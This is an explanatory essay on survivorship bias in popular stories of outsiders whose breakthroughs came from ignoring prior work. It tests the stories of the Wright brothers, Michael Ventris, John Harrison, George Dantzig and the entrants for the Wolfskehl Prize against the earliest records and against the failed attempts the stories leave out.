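# Survivorship bias in stories of breakthroughs made by ignoring prior work

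## Why success stories about outsiders mislead

An old idea holds that outsiders often solve problems that defeat insiders, because outsiders are free of the assumptions that insiders share. An outsider here is someone with no training or record in the problem's field, and an insider is someone trained and active in it. People cite this idea to support first-principles attempts, which start from the problem and basic facts and leave aside prior work, meaning the published results, methods and known failures on the problem.

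In 1667 Thomas Sprat, the historian of the Royal Society, linked inventiveness in a trade with being a stranger to it. He argued that a glance from an angle might reveal a new aspect of nature. *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, an introduction by Dietrich and Oren Harman (2006), traces the idea from Sprat to the sociologists Joseph Ben-David, who wrote on innovation in medicine in 1960, and Robert Merton. Both stressed how much a science can owe to people who move into it from other disciplines. Merton called the outsider's advantage "focused naïveté". *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* (Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, 2017) quotes a later definition of the term as "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories", which lets outsiders attack problems that specialists regard as impossible or uninteresting.

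Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, applied the idea to the largest discoveries. He used "paradigm" to mean the framework of theories, methods and examples that guides a field's everyday research, and wrote that the people who invent a new one have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". He argued that practice has not yet committed them to the old rules, so they more readily notice when the rules stop working.

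The fullest recent case for outsiders is *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress. It argues that insiders are better at working theories out in detail, while outsiders are more willing to replace them, and that expertise leads people to fixate on familiar solutions and miss better ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Lessons Learned From Outside Innovators* similarly describes outsiders as "unburdened by the ingrained norms" of insiders. The usual heroes of these stories are the draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who first saw bacteria; the clockmaker John Harrison, who found a way to measure longitude at sea; the musician William Herschel, who discovered Uranus; and the actress Hedy Lamarr, who helped invent a form of secure wireless communication. They also include professional scientists such as Albert Einstein, Alfred Wegener, Francis Crick and Katalin Karikó.

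These discoveries are real. But everyone on the list succeeded, and a list of successes cannot tell a reader how often the approach works.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter when the cases that failed it are out of sight. The oldest well-known example comes from Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a dialogue of the first century BC. Diagoras the Atheist was on the island of Samothrace when a friend showed him pictures of people who had survived storms at sea, as proof that the gods answer prayers. Diagoras replied that he could see the people who were saved, but "where are those painted who were shipwrecked?"

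Stenudd's *Cosmos of the Ancients* gives a version in which the pictures are votive, meaning that people offered them in thanks after making a vow to the gods. Sailors who made a vow and then drowned could not offer a picture, so a thousand more pictures would not help the friend's argument, even if every one were accurate.

Cicero then tells a second story about Diagoras, in which sailors caught in a storm told him that they deserved their bad luck for taking him aboard. He pointed to other ships in the same distress and asked whether Diagoras was on those too. The sailors had blamed an atheist on board without looking at ships that carried none. Anyone who wants to know whether being an outsider helps needs both of the comparisons Diagoras asked for, in this case with outsiders who failed and with insiders who worked on comparable problems.

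The best-known modern example dates from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage on returning aircraft to estimate how vulnerable each part was. Aircraft hit in the most vulnerable places tended not to return, so a part with few holes on the surviving aircraft could be the part that most needed armour.

An outsider's attempt becomes a story only if the outsider reaches a correct answer, people in the field notice and accept it, and a writer thinks it worth telling. Someone who spends ten years on a problem and gets nowhere seldom publishes anything, and leaves little for a historian to find.

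Careful scholarship on outsiders also often starts with people who succeeded. Dietrich and Harman edited a book of case studies on how moving into biology from another discipline has led to innovation, so they looked for people who innovated. They regret that some outsiders "got away", including the physicist Max Delbrück, Herbert Simon, Isaac Asimov and Goethe, all of them famous. This selection suits their purpose of explaining how people carry ideas from one field to another, but it doesn't show how many people made the same move with the same care and produced nothing of note.

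Sometimes the definition selects for success. The organisation theorist James March, whom Cattani and colleagues quote, described the genius as a badly socialised outsider whose deviant understanding of the world "ultimately turns out to be right". That description excludes anyone whose equally deviant understanding turned out to be wrong.

### The share of breakthroughs and the success rate

Stories about outsiders encourage readers to confuse the share of breakthroughs that outsiders make with outsiders' success rate, which is their breakthroughs divided by all their attempts, including failed ones. A good collection of stories might estimate the share of breakthroughs, but a person deciding whether to take on a problem as an outsider needs the success rate.

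Suppose 10,000 outsiders and 500 insiders try to solve a field's hard problems over thirty years and make ten breakthroughs between them.

| | Attempt count | Breakthroughs | Share of breakthroughs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 10,000 | 8 | 80% | 0.08% |
| Insiders | 500 | 2 | 20% | 0.4% |

A historian who studied the ten breakthroughs would find an outsider behind four out of every five. Yet each outsider had a chance of 1 in 1,250, against 1 in 250 for an insider. Now suppose that only 200 outsiders had tried. The ten stories would be exactly the same, but the outsiders' success rate would be 4%, ten times the insiders' rate. The stories fit both situations equally well, so they cannot show which one holds. (A real estimate also has to allow for the reporting rate, the chance that an attempt with a given outcome becomes publicly known.)

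Kuhn first described the inventors of new paradigms as mostly young or new to their fields, which is a claim about their share of breakthroughs. In the next sentence he wrote that such people are "particularly likely" to see that the old rules have failed, which is a claim about a rate. To support the second claim, he needed to know how many young people and newcomers worked in those fields and saw nothing unusual. In a growing science they make up much of the workforce, so they would make many of the discoveries even if youth and newness gave no advantage. Kuhn acknowledged in a footnote that the evidence was thin. He called the generalisation about youth a cliché that "badly needs systematic investigation", and noted that the best available data, Harvey Lehman's, did not separate fundamental rethinking from other contributions.

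Among roughly 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, the Works in Progress article identifies 18 whose citations explicitly connect artificial intelligence with brain science. Of those 18, 14 (78%) were at least partly interdisciplinary by training. The 78% is a share of breakthroughs, and the article gives no figure for people with mixed training who worked in the same area and won nothing. Selecting winners by their citations probably raises the percentage as well, since a person honoured for joining two fields is likely to have studied both.

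Gradowski (2024), a philosopher of science, wants scientists to be more tolerant of theories that their field dismisses. In *Fringe Theories*, she reports that nearly all the successful fringe theories she studied came from people outside the relevant field or outside institutions altogether. She also concedes that most fringe theories appear to fail, or at least are still waiting for mainstream acceptance. She counts a proposer's lack of training in the relevant discipline as one mark of a fringe theory, so outsiders should be common among the failures as well as the successes. If they are about equally common in both groups, being an outsider does not help predict which fringe theory will succeed.

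Gradowski answers that we can learn little from the failures, because a hostile field gives outsiders' theories a poor chance, and most mainstream theories fail too. This argument has some force. A Works in Progress article reports that interdisciplinary proposals are 20–30 percent less likely to win funding than comparable proposals within one discipline, so a low success rate among outsiders may be partly due to how others treat them. That matters more to someone designing a funding programme than to someone deciding whether to work alone on a problem, who has to deal with the field as it is.

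### Four meanings of "ignoring prior work"

The stories also group together different kinds of outsiders. The Works in Progress writers count people from other disciplines, people who work outside established institutions and people early in their careers. Dietrich and Harman define outsiders by discipline alone, though they agree with an imagined sceptic that there are many ways to be one. Four conditions matter when deciding whether to learn the prior work before attempting a problem.

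Cattani and colleagues use the term "non-certified outsider" for someone who has expertise but no formal certification, such as a degree. Their example is Harrison, a self-taught craftsman from a Lincolnshire village who developed the marine chronometer, an accurate sea-going clock, while the leading astronomers favoured a method based on the moon. Lacking a degree is not evidence of what a person has read. Harrison also worked on the problem for fifty years, and few people could do that and remain ignorant of it.

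John Hopfield was a physicist who entered neuroscience in his forties and showed mathematically how a network of neurons could store and recall memories. He had no formal training in biology, but he drew on a large body of prior work in physics. Success in a case like this may come more from the imported method than from any ignorance of the new field.

"Focused naïveté" describes not having read the prior work, a condition that a first-principles attempt creates on purpose. It can be partial. According to Gradowski, Wegener, a meteorologist with a degree in astronomy, spent a few months reading geology before he made his theory of continental drift public. An insider can also have this naïveté when a problem lies in a part of the field they have never studied.

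Some people remembered as outsiders had read the prior work and rejected its assumptions. Einstein is counted as an outsider because he was a patent examiner without an academic post when he published his 1905 papers. But Kuhn cites Einstein's recollection that, before he had any substitute for classical mechanics, he could see how its known anomalies were related, among them black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect. Kuhn describes the inventor of a new paradigm as someone "deeply immersed in crisis", which requires knowing what has gone wrong in the field. Karikó, similarly, held a faculty position and researched messenger RNA for years while others discouraged her. What she disregarded was their opinion of the subject's prospects.

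Evidence about one of these conditions does not apply to the others. Einstein's example, if anything, supports learning a field's difficulties well and doubting its assumptions, not skipping its literature.

### Why risky methods look best among survivors

Missing failures leave the success rate unknown, and they also favour some practices over others, in particular by making risky practices look good. Jerker Denrell, a researcher in organisational behaviour, showed this in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), a study of how firms learn from other firms. The firms that anyone can observe are the survivors of a process that has eliminated a large part of the original population, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. Denrell called this the undersampling of failure.

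The argument depends on how widely results spread. Krakovsky (2004), describing Denrell's research for Stanford's business school, explains that firms with risky strategies tend to perform very well or very badly, while firms with conservative strategies end up near the middle. Suppose that 100 firms adopt a cautious practice and each earns 50. Another 100 adopt a risky practice, and half of them earn 100 while the other half earn nothing and close. Both groups average 50, but an observer who arrives later finds 100 cautious firms earning 50 and 50 risky firms earning 100, and concludes that taking risks doubles earnings.

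The risky practice can look better even when it is worse on average. If 80 of the 100 risky firms had closed, the group's average would be 20, far below that of the cautious firms. The 20 survivors would still be earning 100 each and would look like the firms to copy.

Denrell found that survivorship bias favors "unreliable, uninformed practices" and practices that concentrate resources instead of spreading them. A first-principles attempt is uninformed by design, and it often concentrates years of one person's work on one idea. Reading the prior work probably narrows the range of results, because readers learn which approaches are dead ends and tend to take up methods that others have used. Skipping it should therefore produce more complete failures and, perhaps, a few results that nobody who followed the literature would have reached. First-principles attempts would then be prominent among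 spectacular successes even if they did no better on average than informed work, or did worse.

Survivorship bias is also stronger in stories about science than among firms. A firm with middling results stays in business and remains visible, whereas a researcher who reads the literature and improves a known method by a few percent gets a paper but no magazine profile. The stories therefore leave out the moderate successes of informed work as well as the failures of uninformed work.

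The same problem affects the traits that the stories praise. Denrell told Krakovsky that the idea came to him in a seminar where the speaker described serial entrepreneurs as unusually persistent and able to win support from sceptics. He realised that people also need these traits "in order to fail spectacularly", since a person who gives up early or persuades nobody cannot lose much money on a bad idea. Outsider stories often feature such persistence, though people with wrong theories can be just as determined. The biochemist Peter Mitchell left academia and set up a small laboratory in a manor house, where he developed an unpopular theory of how cells make energy that later won him a Nobel Prize. Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they were linked to stomach ulcers.

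Finding data on the failures would not remove the bias by itself, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the outcome. Denrell observed that people call a management decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. Similarly, people may credit an outsider who ignored expert opinion with a fresh eye if the idea worked, and with not having done the reading if it failed. Denrell also conceded that even a full set of successes and failures would leave the causes uncertain, because performance data are noisy, many variables are involved and luck plays a part. He still thought the failures were worth studying, if only to learn what does not work.

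## Checking whether the solver really ignored prior work

Calculating the success rate of first-principles attempts requires an accurate count of successes as well as a count of attempts. If a solver had studied the prior work, counting their success as a first-principles one makes the approach look better than it is. A reader can check this before doing any statistics.

### A procedure for checking a story

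1. Find the earliest account by the solver. Letters, notebooks and manuscripts from before the success are the most useful, because the writer did not yet know which ideas would work. Interviews and memoirs are weaker evidence, and retellings by strangers are weaker still.
2. List what the solver had read and whom they had worked with, including teachers, correspondents, lenders and paid helpers.
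3. Decide which of the four kinds of ignoring took place: lacking credentials, coming from another field, not reading the prior work, or reading it and rejecting part of it.
4. Ask whether the work that the solver had not read, or had rejected, made a difference. Ignorance can have helped only if knowing the work would have misled the solver or put them off trying.

Nobody can answer the last question with certainty, because it is about what would have happened otherwise, but some facts can help. One is whether a well-informed person solved the same problem independently, since that would show that knowing the field was no barrier. Others are whether the solver shared the field's mistaken assumption until late in the work, and whether they lost time because they didn't know something insiders could have told them.

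### The Wright brothers

In the popular version of the Wright brothers' story, the two bicycle makers found that the experts' published figures on wings were wrong, discarded them and built the first successful aeroplane using their own data.

The earliest evidence suggests that the Wright brothers sought out prior work. In May 1899, before he and his brother Orville had built a glider, Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution asking for its papers on flight and a list of other works in English. In the letter, which *Information, Please* reproduces, he called himself an enthusiast but not a crank with "pet theories", and said he wished to use "all that is already known" and then add a little to it. The Smithsonian sent four pamphlets and a list that included works by Octave Chanute, Samuel Langley and James Means. The following year, Wilbur began writing to Chanute, an engineer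 and a leading authority on gliders.

The brothers did come to doubt the published data. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, had published a table of a curved wing's lift at each angle to the wind. Chanute (1900), in *Octave Chanute to Wilber Wright*, told Wilbur that he had tested Lilienthal's figures with models and found close agreement. But the Wrights' own gliders lifted less than they had calculated, so in October 1901 they mounted a curved surface and a flat one on a horizontal bicycle wheel and let the wind push them against each other. According to the table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5 degrees, but Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, reported that it took 18 degrees.

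If the brothers had stopped there, they would have been outsiders who had apparently overturned an expert's life work. Instead they tested 38 model wings in a wind tunnel. By mid-December, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they had found to their surprise that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. (In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The impact of the tunnel*, which covers the full series of more than 200 surfaces, the Commission does credit them with finding some inaccuracies in his data.) The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, a much older number that engineers used to convert wind speed into pressure. The calculation was

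lift = k × V² × S × C

where k is the coefficient, V the speed of the air, S the area of the wing and C Lilienthal's figure for its shape and angle. Lift is proportional to k, so anyone who uses .005 where the right value is about .003 overestimates the lift by two thirds, however good the value of C.

The lower number was not new either. In another letter to Chanute ten days later, Wright (1901) discussed Chanute's statement that .005 came from experimenters who worked in natural wind and .003 from those who worked in still air. The prior work contained both the error and a much better value, and the brothers contributed a series of tests good enough for choosing between them.

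The Wright brothers were outsiders by training, but they had read the literature and rejected one number from it after measuring it themselves. In 1903 Wilbur wrote to George Spratt, another experimenter, "I like to sift all the truth out before I give up an error."

### Michael Ventris and Linear B

Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece. Michael Ventris, an architect, deciphered it in 1952, about half a century after Arthur Evans began unearthing the tablets at Knossos. The language turned out to be Greek, a possibility that Evans had dismissed and very few scholars had taken seriously. Ventris can therefore seem a perfect example of an amateur who saw what the professionals missed because of their assumptions.

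The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* describes how much of Michael Ventris's method came from two American scholars. One of them, Emmett Bennett, worked out which marks were separate signs and which were the same sign in different handwriting. Until he had done so, nobody could count the signs reliably. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) calls Bennett's achievement probably the most overlooked in popular accounts.

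Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College, compared groups of words in the script that differed by a single sign. She showed that the language changed the endings of its words, as Italian does in *buono* and *buona*. Written in syllables, those two words would end in the signs for *no* and *na*, which share a consonant. Kober could therefore begin a grid of signs with related sounds without knowing any of the sounds.

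Ventris extended the grid with statistics and more examples of word endings. In 1950 he had also sent a questionnaire to twenty other scholars and circulated their answers. Early in 1952 he guessed that a few words on the Knossos tablets were Cretan place names. If one of them was the harbour Amnisos, spelled *a-mi-ni-so*, the grid gave him the vowel or consonant of many other signs. Another word came out as *ko-no-so*, or Knossos, and each new value let him read more words.

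The most useful fact for judging the story is that until that year Ventris thought the language was probably Etruscan or a relative of it. Like nearly everyone else, he had rejected Greek, and he changed his mind only when the grid kept producing Greek words. He had shared the profession's mistaken assumption despite being an outsider, and he gave it up because of a method he had built largely on prior work.

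Ventris gave his own account of the decipherment in a book published in 1956, as his collaborator Chadwick (1970) notes. The answer was already known by then. But he had also recorded his progress in a series of "Work Notes", which the University of Cambridge says he circulated to scholars in various countries. He wrote most of them while he was still wrong about the language, so they are a better place to start for a reader who wants to know what he assumed.

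Ventris was one of the best-read people in the world on Linear B, so the story that he was an outsider is true only of his credentials. He was not a professional classicist, he gave up his job to work on the script, and he made the decisive guesses.

### John Harrison and the longitude prize

Harrison's story has more in its favour. The familiar version comes from Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995), whose subtitle calls him a lone genius. The historian Higgitt (2017), who helped curate a longitude exhibition at the National Maritime Museum in Greenwich, summarises this version in *Challenging Tropes* as a race in which an ingenious outsider solved a problem that had baffled the scientific elite and won the prize despite their prejudice.

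Harrison's method of finding longitude with a clock was not new in principle, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, and Higgitt notes that others had built marine timekeepers before him. Cattani and colleagues also report that a visiting clergyman gave him a copy of lectures on natural philosophy by the Cambridge mathematician Nicolas Saunderson, and that he learned physics and astronomy from these and from Newton's *Principia*. In a manuscript of 1730, before he had built a sea clock, he discussed the accuracy of contemporary clocks, the errors of pendulums and the effects of temperature, according to the catalogue entry for Cambridge University Library's *Harrison MS on Clock No. 1*.

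Harrison did not work alone, either. Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, sent him to George Graham, perhaps the finest clockmaker in London. Harrison remembered their first meeting lasting from ten in the morning until eight at night. Graham lent him money without interest and helped him win the support of the Royal Society, which gave him its highest award, the Copley Medal, in 1749. The Board of Longitude, which judged proposals, paid for his experiments from 1737. His son William, who became one of the Board's bitterest critics, conceded that until about 1761 the Harrisons had "no difficulties to encounter besides those which nature threw in our way".

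Jonathan Betts, a curator in Greenwich, took the first sea clock apart for repair and concluded that Harrison must have had skilled help with its brass parts. Johnson (2013), in *Longitude pioneer was not a 'lone genius'*, quotes Sobel's reply that Harrison conceived the clocks, and that paying others to make some of the parts did not diminish this. She has a point, since help with the brasswork does not show that anyone else supplied the ideas.

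Some of those ideas were unusual, so the popular claim is partly right here. A pendulum clock's escapement is the mechanism that gives the pendulum a small push as it swings. Graham's clocks had a heavy pendulum with a small swing, and their escapements needed oil, which changes with age and temperature, so the pushes varied. Harrison made an escapement that ran without oil and gave the pendulum a wide swing. He reasoned that a pendulum's power to regulate a clock grows with the square of the arc it swings through. By that rule, a pendulum that swings through 3 degrees would have to weigh 48 pounds to match a 3-pound pendulum that swings through 12.

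Harrison attacked Graham's design in a pamphlet of 1775, which Heskin (2011) put into modern English in *Concerning Such Mechanism*. Harrison recalled that when Graham first showed him the design, he thought one of them had to be mad. If his memory was right, he had designed his own clocks in Lincolnshire before he saw the leading London design, and rejected that design when he saw it. He was 82 when the pamphlet appeared and felt that the government had cheated him, so his account deserves some caution. But it fits the manuscript of 1730, and he still described Graham in the pamphlet as a worthy friend.

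Harrison was probably right about pendulums, too. He predicted that his next clock would keep time to within a second in 100 days, which most clockmakers disbelieved for two centuries. Oxford University Press' *How John Harrison invented the first portable precision timekeeper* (2020) reports that a modern clock by Martin Burgess, built on Harrison's principles, has easily done so in independent trials. Royal Museums Greenwich thinks his lack of standard training was significant, because his wide pendulum swings, method of temperature compensation and use of wood all departed from what clockmakers assumed. His knowledge of carpentry also helped. He made bearings from lignum vitae, a hardwood that contains its own lubricant, and a clockmaker trained in brass and steel might not have thought of using it.

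Lack of theory may also have slowed Harrison. Cattani and colleagues say that his third sea clock, which took him seventeen years, fell short of the required accuracy because he did not fully understand the physics of the springs that controlled its balance wheels. Harrison said that the balances in his first three machines moved too slowly, and that he discovered this by accident. His successful fourth timekeeper, a large watch finished in 1759, had a small, fast balance.

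Harrison's case supports a narrower claim than the legend. He had no formal training but had read some physics, and he worked out a better pendulum clock away from the influence of the best clockmakers. Not having learned the standard practice seems to have helped him. He then needed the insiders' money, introductions and sea trials to turn his ideas into a way of finding longitude.

### George Dantzig's homework

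Mathematicians often tell a favourite story about George Dantzig, who later founded linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. As a student, he arrived late to a lecture, copied two famous unsolved statistics problems from the blackboard and solved them, believing they were homework.

The main facts are true. *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986) records Dantzig's own account, given in 1984, some 45 years after the event. He said he apologised to his professor, Jerzy Neyman, for taking so long, because the problems "seemed to be a little harder to do than usual". About six weeks later, Neyman woke him on a Sunday morning with one of the solutions, wanting to submit it for publication. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, confirms that both problems were open questions. Neyman later accepted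 the two solutions as Dantzig's doctoral thesis.

Dantzig was a trained mathematician, though, not an outsider, even if he had taken few courses in statistics. His father was a mathematician who, by Dantzig's estimate, gave him more than ten thousand geometry problems while he was at school. Dantzig did graduate work in mathematics at Michigan, then reviewed one of Neyman's papers while working as a government statistician. The paper excited him enough that he moved to Berkeley to finish his doctorate under Neyman, whom he considered the world's leading mathematical statistician.

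Dantzig did not know that others had tried the problems and failed. Whether this helped him is less clear than most retellings suggest. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, quotes him as saying that if he had known the problems were unsolved, he would probably have become discouraged and never solved them. But in the interview, Dantzig gives that sentence as the moral of a sermon. He had told the story to a minister who sat next to him on an aeroplane, and the minister put it into a book on positive thinking. Dantzig called the published version "a bit garbled and exaggerated but essentially correct", which may mean that he accepted the moral or only that the minister had the events roughly right.

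The evidence is mixed. Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald, who also did the analysis of returning aircraft, was about to publish a paper with the same main result as Dantzig's solution to the second problem. Wald had reached it without knowing of Dantzig's thesis, and the two men published jointly. So an expert could solve that problem, although Wald did so about a decade after Dantzig.

Another episode in the interview supports the idea that beliefs about prior work can discourage people. As a first-year undergraduate, Dantzig wrote a paper on an efficient way to extract iodine from water. His chemistry professor found the idea very interesting but was sure that someone must have published it already. Two years later, the embarrassed professor showed him a new paper with the same idea. A literature search would have helped Dantzig by showing that the idea was still new.

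Dantzig's homework is therefore a fair example of solving a problem without knowing it was considered difficult, but it is poor evidence for attempting a problem without learning the field, because he had already learned most of what he needed.

### How retelling removes the prior work

Solvers lose some of the detail themselves, because they often give their fullest account years later, when they know which of their ideas succeeded and may have a reputation or a payment to defend. Cattani and colleagues warn that retrospective accounts tend to neglect the concrete details that shaped people's actions, so they relied on the Board of Longitude's minutes. Journalists also tend to reach the solver late. *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), the brothers' first popular account of their experiments, appeared nine years after Wilbur's letter to the Smithsonian. Until then,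 the magazine's editor noted, their statements had been brief and had not explained how they obtained their results, which left other people free to supply an explanation.

Dantzig spoke at length about his father's geometry problems and his graduate training a few pages before he described the blackboard problems, but the blackboard story is the part that later tellers repeat. Computational Complexity (2014), a blog on theoretical computer science, traces to Dantzig a story in which a young John von Neumann copies down four open problems and returns the next day ashamed that he has solved only two. INFORMS says that Dantzig also inspired the scene in the film *Good Will Hunting* in which a janitor solves a problem on a hallway blackboard. Both retellings replace a doctoral student who had a strong mathematical background with a more dramatic character, a prodigy in one and a janitor in the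 other.

Audiences like these plots and are hard to talk out of them. Higgitt and her colleagues designed their 2014 exhibition to show that the clock and the astronomical method developed side by side and that navigators used them together. They put Harrison's three large clocks in a single case against a wall, facing the astronomical exhibits. On busy days visitors queued for the clocks anyway. The *New York Times* headlined its review "The Race That Changed the World and Made the Watch", and Higgitt thought the reviewer had barely noticed the astronomy. She points out that the astronomical method had no single hero, because it depended on theorists, observers, calculators and instrument makers. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, calls the usual tale the "comforting plot" of a lone hero whom authority mistreats and posterity vindicates.

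Writers found the untaught genius appealing long before modern journalism. *James Short and John Harrison* (Bennett, 2014) shows that the President of the Royal Society praised Harrison's "natural and uncommon genius" when he presented the Copley Medal, saying that it had carried him further than the rules of the craft could have. An obituary in 1777 suggested that "the want of education" might even have strengthened his abilities. Bennett argues that natural genius seemed the obvious explanation to Londoners who saw these astonishing machines beside a plain-spoken country carpenter, so they had no reason to ask what he had read.

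People choose which prior work to mention in the story after they know the outcome. Once a marine timekeeper had worked, people remembered Newton as the authority who wrongly backed astronomy against clocks. Schaffer replies that Newton was right that clocks alone could never be enough. A navigator still needs the sky to find the local time, and cannot recover a lost longitude from a clock that has stopped. Newton's 1725 letter, quoted by Cattani and colleagues, is somewhat harsher than this defence implies, since he called astronomy "the only right method" and refused to meddle with any other. But he was judging the clocks of his day, which could not yet do the job.

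Stories of a breakthrough can also leave out the solver's other disagreements with experts. In his pamphlet attacking Graham's clocks, Harrison announced that he had discovered the true scale of music, which every musician and mathematician had missed, and complained that even Handel tuned his organ wrongly. Musicians did not adopt his scale, and it seldom appears in stories about longitude. He rejected the experts as confidently in music as in clockmaking, but people who know only about the clocks see an outsider whose independent judgement was right. Survivorship bias can therefore affect which of a person's ideas we remember, as well as which people we remember.

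Retelling can also exaggerate a debt to prior work. Dayton History Books, which takes the Wrights' side in their quarrel with the Smithsonian, says the Institution's 1910 annual report misplaced a quotation from Wilbur and so helped create the impression that the brothers had relied on Langley's scientific work. Langley had run the Smithsonian and had tried to build an aeroplane. According to this account, Wilbur had said only that he found it encouraging that the head of a scientific institution believed in human flight. An institution with a stake in the credit has reasons to shape the story, so it's worth checking a claimed influence against the solver's own words as carefully as a claimed lack of one.

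## Finding the attempts that failed

Checking a story shows whether the success counts, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts, and most failed attempts disappear before anyone can count them. Before a solution became famous, someone started it, finished it and submitted it to a journal, a prize committee or an investor. An editor or a judge then accepted it, and other people retold it. Failures can disappear at any of these stages.

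### Where failures disappear

Attempts that were started but never finished are the hardest to count, because people who drop an idea rarely tell anyone. One of the few figures comes from Astebro (2003), who examined 1,091 inventions in *The Return to Independent Invention* and found that only 7 to 9 percent reached the market.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits measured what happens between finishing a study and publishing it. They used the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of adults. Researchers compete for a place, reviewers check each proposal, and samples must be large enough to detect an effect. The archive lists every experiment, whatever its result. The team searched for a paper from each experiment run from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind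 more than 100 experiments for which they found none.

Of the 221 experiments that could be classified, about 60% of those that supported the researchers' hypotheses were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses failed. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, but they wrote up nearly all the results that supported their hypotheses.

Editors did little of this filtering. Once researchers had written a paper, its result made no significant difference to whether a journal published it. On the study's rounded figures, about 57% of the written-up null results were published, against about 63% of the strong ones. Most of the loss happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up. Of 26 who explained by email why they had dropped a null result, 15 thought nobody would publish it, nine had turned to other projects, and two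 had gone on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. Anyone looking for a field's failures will therefore find few in journals' rejection files and will do better to ask the researchers.

At the last stage, an attempt can be on the public record while the account of it leaves out its failure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) come closest to measuring this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so few were missing entirely. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did.

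The later teams all registered their trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, and had to declare there which outcome was the main one. None of the earlier teams had done so, which left them free to measure several outcomes and lead with whichever came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and could have reported a success if their teams had been allowed to choose their main outcome afterwards.

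Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Their sample is small, and other things changed around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for new treatments to do better. The 8% may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of the 120 very large trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, though this is still well below 57%.

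A person who sets out to solve one problem, fails, and finds something else of value on the way appears in the stories as a success. A count of attempts at the original problem should still include the failure.

Franco and colleagues, and Kaplan and Irvin, measured hidden failures mostly among insiders, who had grants and institutions that kept files. Outsiders' failed attempts usually have no grant or registry entry, so they probably disappear earlier and more often, though neither study tested this.

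### The Wolfskehl Prize

A few records include outsiders' failed attempts. The most famous concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1908 the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl, for the first proof. The money gave amateurs a reason to send in work they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and the society saved what it received.

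*The Early History of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Paulo Ribenboim, 1979) prints a 1974 letter about the entries for the Wolfskehl Prize, written by F. Schlichting, the assistant in Göttingen who then had to answer them. The academy registered 621 solutions in the first year. Nobody ever counted the total, but by 1974 the correspondence filled about three metres of shelf. One man sent the first half of his proof and offered the second half for 1,000 marks. The academy's secretary sent back complete nonsense at once and passed anything that looked like mathematics to the mathematics department, which still had three or four letters a month to answer.

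Three or four letters a month from 1909 to 1974, plus the 621, comes to roughly 3,000 to 3,700 attempts. Three metres of paper is some 30,000 sheets, or eight to ten per attempt including the replies, which is plausible. If letters kept arriving at that rate until 1997, when the academy awarded the prize, the total would be between 3,800 and 4,800. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, also gives the number of attempts as "thousands".

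The true figure is probably higher, because the monthly rate leaves out the nonsense that the secretary returned, and entries came faster in the early years. In those years, mathematical journals stopped printing the yearly announcement because they were flooded with letters and manuscripts. Some people wrote more than once, so there were fewer people than letters.

Schlichting wrote that nearly all the solutions used little more than school mathematics, and that the senders often had a technical education and a failed career. This was only his impression, and he was tired of the job, but it suggests that most of the senders were outsiders in the sense that they lacked training in number theory.

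Andrew Wiles, who finally solved the problem, was an insider with a doctorate in number theory from Cambridge and a job at Princeton. According to the German science news service idw, work by Gerhard Frey, Jean-Pierre Serre and Ken Ribet from 1985 onwards had tied Fermat's theorem to a central conjecture of modern number theory. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, experts found a gap in it, and he closed it with his colleague Richard Taylor. A careless writer could still turn this into an outsider story. The Daily Telegraph's *The Wolfskehl Prize* describes how Wiles became obsessed with the theorem at the age of ten and later worked on it in secrecy for eight years. But he had spent the years in between learning the field, and he acknowledged the work of his peers in his acceptance speech.

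The prize drew several thousand attempts, most of them apparently from outsiders, and none of the outsiders succeeded. This record omits people who tried and gave up before writing to Göttingen. The outsiders' success rate is already zero, so counting these people would only make that result more convincing.

The record can't be used to compare outsiders with insiders, though, because insiders' failures are mostly missing from it. A professional who tries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and finds his own mistake sends nothing to Göttingen. A few insiders did fail in public. In 1847 the mathematician Gabriel Lamé presented a proof to the Paris academy, and Joseph Liouville saw that it relied on an assumption Lamé had not proved. The academy later held its own competition and received eleven memoirs, none of which solved the problem. Comparing Wiles's one success with thousands of outsiders'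 failures would exaggerate the advantage of training, because nobody knows how many trained people also failed.

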